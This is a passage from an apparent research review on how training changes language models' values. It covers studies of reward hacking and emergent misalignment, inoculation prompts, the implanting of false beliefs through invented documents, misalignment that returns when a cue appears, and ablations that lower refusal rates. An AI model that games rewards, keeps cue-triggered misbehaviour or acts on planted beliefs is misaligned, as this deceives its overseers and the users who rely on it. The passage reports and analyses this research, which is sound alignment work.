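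The value seems at first to follow how the act is classified, not the act itself. Jose and Stastny tested this by trying to change the classification in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had seen none of the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs.

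They also checked that such documents can affect later training. A second set, about 19,000 documents, said that reward hackers prefer to judge acts by their consequences, a link the model didn't already make. After a model trained on these documents learned to hack, it justified its ethical choices by consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could add an association but could not override the one between hacking and bad conduct that the model had learned from its original training text.

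This fits coexistence rather well, since the model endorses the new classification when asked, while the old one determines what it learns from its own behaviour. However, the documents may have strengthened the old association by mentioning hacking so often. They also made the model worse on the blackmail test before it had learned to hack. The experiment used only one model and one set of problems. It also used far less text than the model's original training, so more text might succeed.

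Inoculation is also a less clean test of classification than it seems. Researchers have successfully inoculated a model against insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which does not permit the act and if anything makes it sound worse. One explanation is that training changes a network only to the extent that its output is wrong. A prompt that already brings out the bad behaviour leaves less error to correct, so the model's behaviour without the prompt changes less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a supporting finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly also inoculate better against it.

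A related method marks the bad examples with a newly invented tag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied it to risky advice written in German, in capitals, in verse or in the style of Shakespeare. The model picked up these styles beyond the tagged examples, but the tag largely suppressed the misalignment, so it didn't just make the model ignore the examples. The tag worked less well than an inoculation prompt.

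### Implanted facts

Many values depend on facts, so a developer might try to change a model's judgments by changing what it takes to be true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they usually trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

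Training on the documents had surprisingly wide effects. A model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim influenced its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries. A persuasive prompt had similar effects, but models that had only read a prompt often gave up the claim when another model argued with them, while most of those trained on documents kept it. Editing the weights that seemed to store a fact worked poorly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt, and found that even this held up less well under repeated challenge than training on documents.

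Implanted beliefs were less robust when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is perhaps the closest parallel to the students who know that fire isn't matter and still hesitate. The parallel does not extend to fast and slow answers, because when Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and varied how long it reasoned before answering, longer reasoning did not restore the true belief.

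They also examined the networks' internal activity with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods still detected most of them, but not the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference needn't mean the network disbelieves the claim, since the training documents themselves may leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this, finding that such training biases a network's activity towards the implanted material.

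These results do not distinguish sharply between the accounts of conceptual change. Every account allows a new fact to change a judgment without changing any moral concept, as in the peanut biscuit example. Slocum and colleagues say that they did not test normative beliefs.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes a little closer, because it tested negative and positive versions of its beliefs and the researchers had predicted which behaviour each would affect. Two of the predictions held throughout. Other measures, including confidence and trust, shifted according to whether the belief was negative or positive, regardless of its subject. One measure moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and conformity didn't change. The models refused 94 to 100% of harmful requests in every condition, so a belief can change much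 of a model's conduct while leaving a separately trained value in place.

### Good conduct in the wrong place

Most developers try to avoid training on bad examples, so it is an odd way to learn about values. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, used only examples that were right in their context. For instance, they trained four small open models to keep and share research data, then asked them about the personal data of people who use a mobile app. They trained other models to select farm animals by sex, then asked them about fairness between men and women. Each training set had about 1,000 examples.

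| Test | Misaligned answers before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9 | 17.0–18.3 |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8 | 27.2–31.4 |

For the safety tests, the models had learned from factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs.

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject, unlike in emergent misalignment. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy training did not reliably help, but 50 examples of good answers about privacy returned the rate to its starting level. The simple network with two weights would behave in much the same way.

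Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similar representations inside the network. Before training, the network represented questions about research data and about app users similarly, so training moved both in the same direction. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings. They had deliberately made the test questions resemble the training questions, but the effect persisted, somewhat weaker, when another model reworded them.

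These models could still distinguish the two contexts for sharing data but had stopped doing so. They had treated the contexts differently before the fine-tuning, and a few good examples in the prompt nearly always restored the difference. In this they differ from a six-year-old who mixes up weight and density, who, on Smith and colleagues' account, does not yet have separate concepts of the two.

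*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) suggests that similarity inside the network matters more generally. It measures how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others. Predictions based on the network's activity had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Predictions based on verbal descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, hardly better than chance.

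### Old behaviour behind a cue

Emergent misalignment often seems to disappear when developers mix harmless data into the training or add it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it was gone by asking the models questions that resembled the bad training data.

| Training | Model | Cue in the question or prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
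| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note about preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The behaviour that the cue triggered was as broad as the original kind. For example, when asked how to relieve boredom on a fishing trip, the model trained on recipes could give harmful advice unrelated to food.

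Inoculated models have the same weakness. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already found that the prompt "You write insecure code" brings back some of the suppressed behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. In some runs, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, had the same effect.

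These results resemble coexistence, but most of them lack an old concept and a new one. In the mixed datasets, the model learned the good and bad behaviour at the same time, and may have learned to behave differently in different settings. Only the model that received harmless chats after the insecure code had something like an old behaviour and a new one. About one in 240 of its answers was still misaligned, which is weak evidence that a value survived. The Anthropic study offers stronger evidence. After safety training on ordinary conversations, misalignment vanished from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks. However, the training may never have changed how the model behaved outside conversations.

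When a person's childhood theory of matter survives after they learn a new one, both theories are about the same things. To show the same kind of survival in a network, researchers would have to train the new judgment on the same cases as the old one and find the old judgment returning on those cases.

### Evaluation, description and action

Hare and McDowell disagreed about whether the description in a value-laden concept can be separated from the evaluation. Some studies have looked for separate directions in a network's activity, but they don't quite test this question.

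*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that a model's activity at the end of a request reflects whether the request is harmful, while its activity at the markers that follow reflects whether it will refuse. Removing the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in one Llama model. In a specially designed task, pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect to pushing it along the refusal direction. A network can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. But "harmful" is already an evaluation, so the result separates making a judgment from acting on it, as with the trustee who knows what is good for orphans but builds a racecourse.

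Identifying a moral direction in a network is harder than it seems. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models. The attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between words) that seemed to handle moral judgments were just as necessary for judgments about other norms and for plain descriptions. The features that seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt. Descriptive phrases after that word activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. A developer who edited such a feature might think she had changed the model's values when she had mostly changed its response to that word.

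Other studies differ on how unified a network's values are. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six areas of morality proposed by psychologists, and found that the six directions did not collapse into one. *Value Entanglement* (2026), however, reports that some models mix up different kinds of good. Its test sentences vary in morality and, independently, in grammar or in the price of background objects, so the test can detect a model that rates a kind act lower because of a spelling mistake. This mixing looks more like a fused concept than anything in the fine-tuning studies, but nobody has followed it through training to see whether the different kinds of good separate.

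One bad trait can also change without another. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) pushed a model's activity in an antisocial direction, which increased exploitation, grandiosity and aggression but left deception unchanged, including on one of the two deception questions, about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. This suggests that bad conduct has several sources, rather than the single source suggested by the persona found in emergent misalignment. Both could be right if a broad persona draws on separate traits.

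### Learning after release

After release, a model usually stores what it learns in a memory that it reads back later. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories changed the settings that agents chose when using software tools, in every model tested. A small share of biased memories was enough for nearly the full effect. The agents' weights didn't change, so this doesn't show a concept changing. No study seems to have followed the moral concepts of a deployed model whose weights keep changing.

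*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proposes a way to preserve a value under those conditions. The method separates the network's changing representation from a readout, the part that turns the representation into a judgment about whether an action helps or harms. After each proposed learning step, it adjusts the readout so that every required judgment stays the same, with some margin. If that would need very large weights, it tries a smaller step, and if no step works, it keeps the old network.

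The limit on the weights matters because learning can move two representations closer together. Suppose a helpful and a harmful action differ by 1 along some direction, and the readout's outputs must differ by 1 to tell them apart. A weight of 1 is enough. If learning shrinks the difference between the representations to 0.01, the readout needs a weight of 100, and a disturbance of 0.005 in the representation then changes the judgment by 0.5, which could reverse it.

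This does what de Blanc wanted for goals, and it can also reject a new ontology that would blur an important distinction. But it protects only the judgments on its list. If the list had contained only plain lies and honest statements, the car seller's model would still refuse the plain lie however much it learned, but its treatment of the joke could change at every step.
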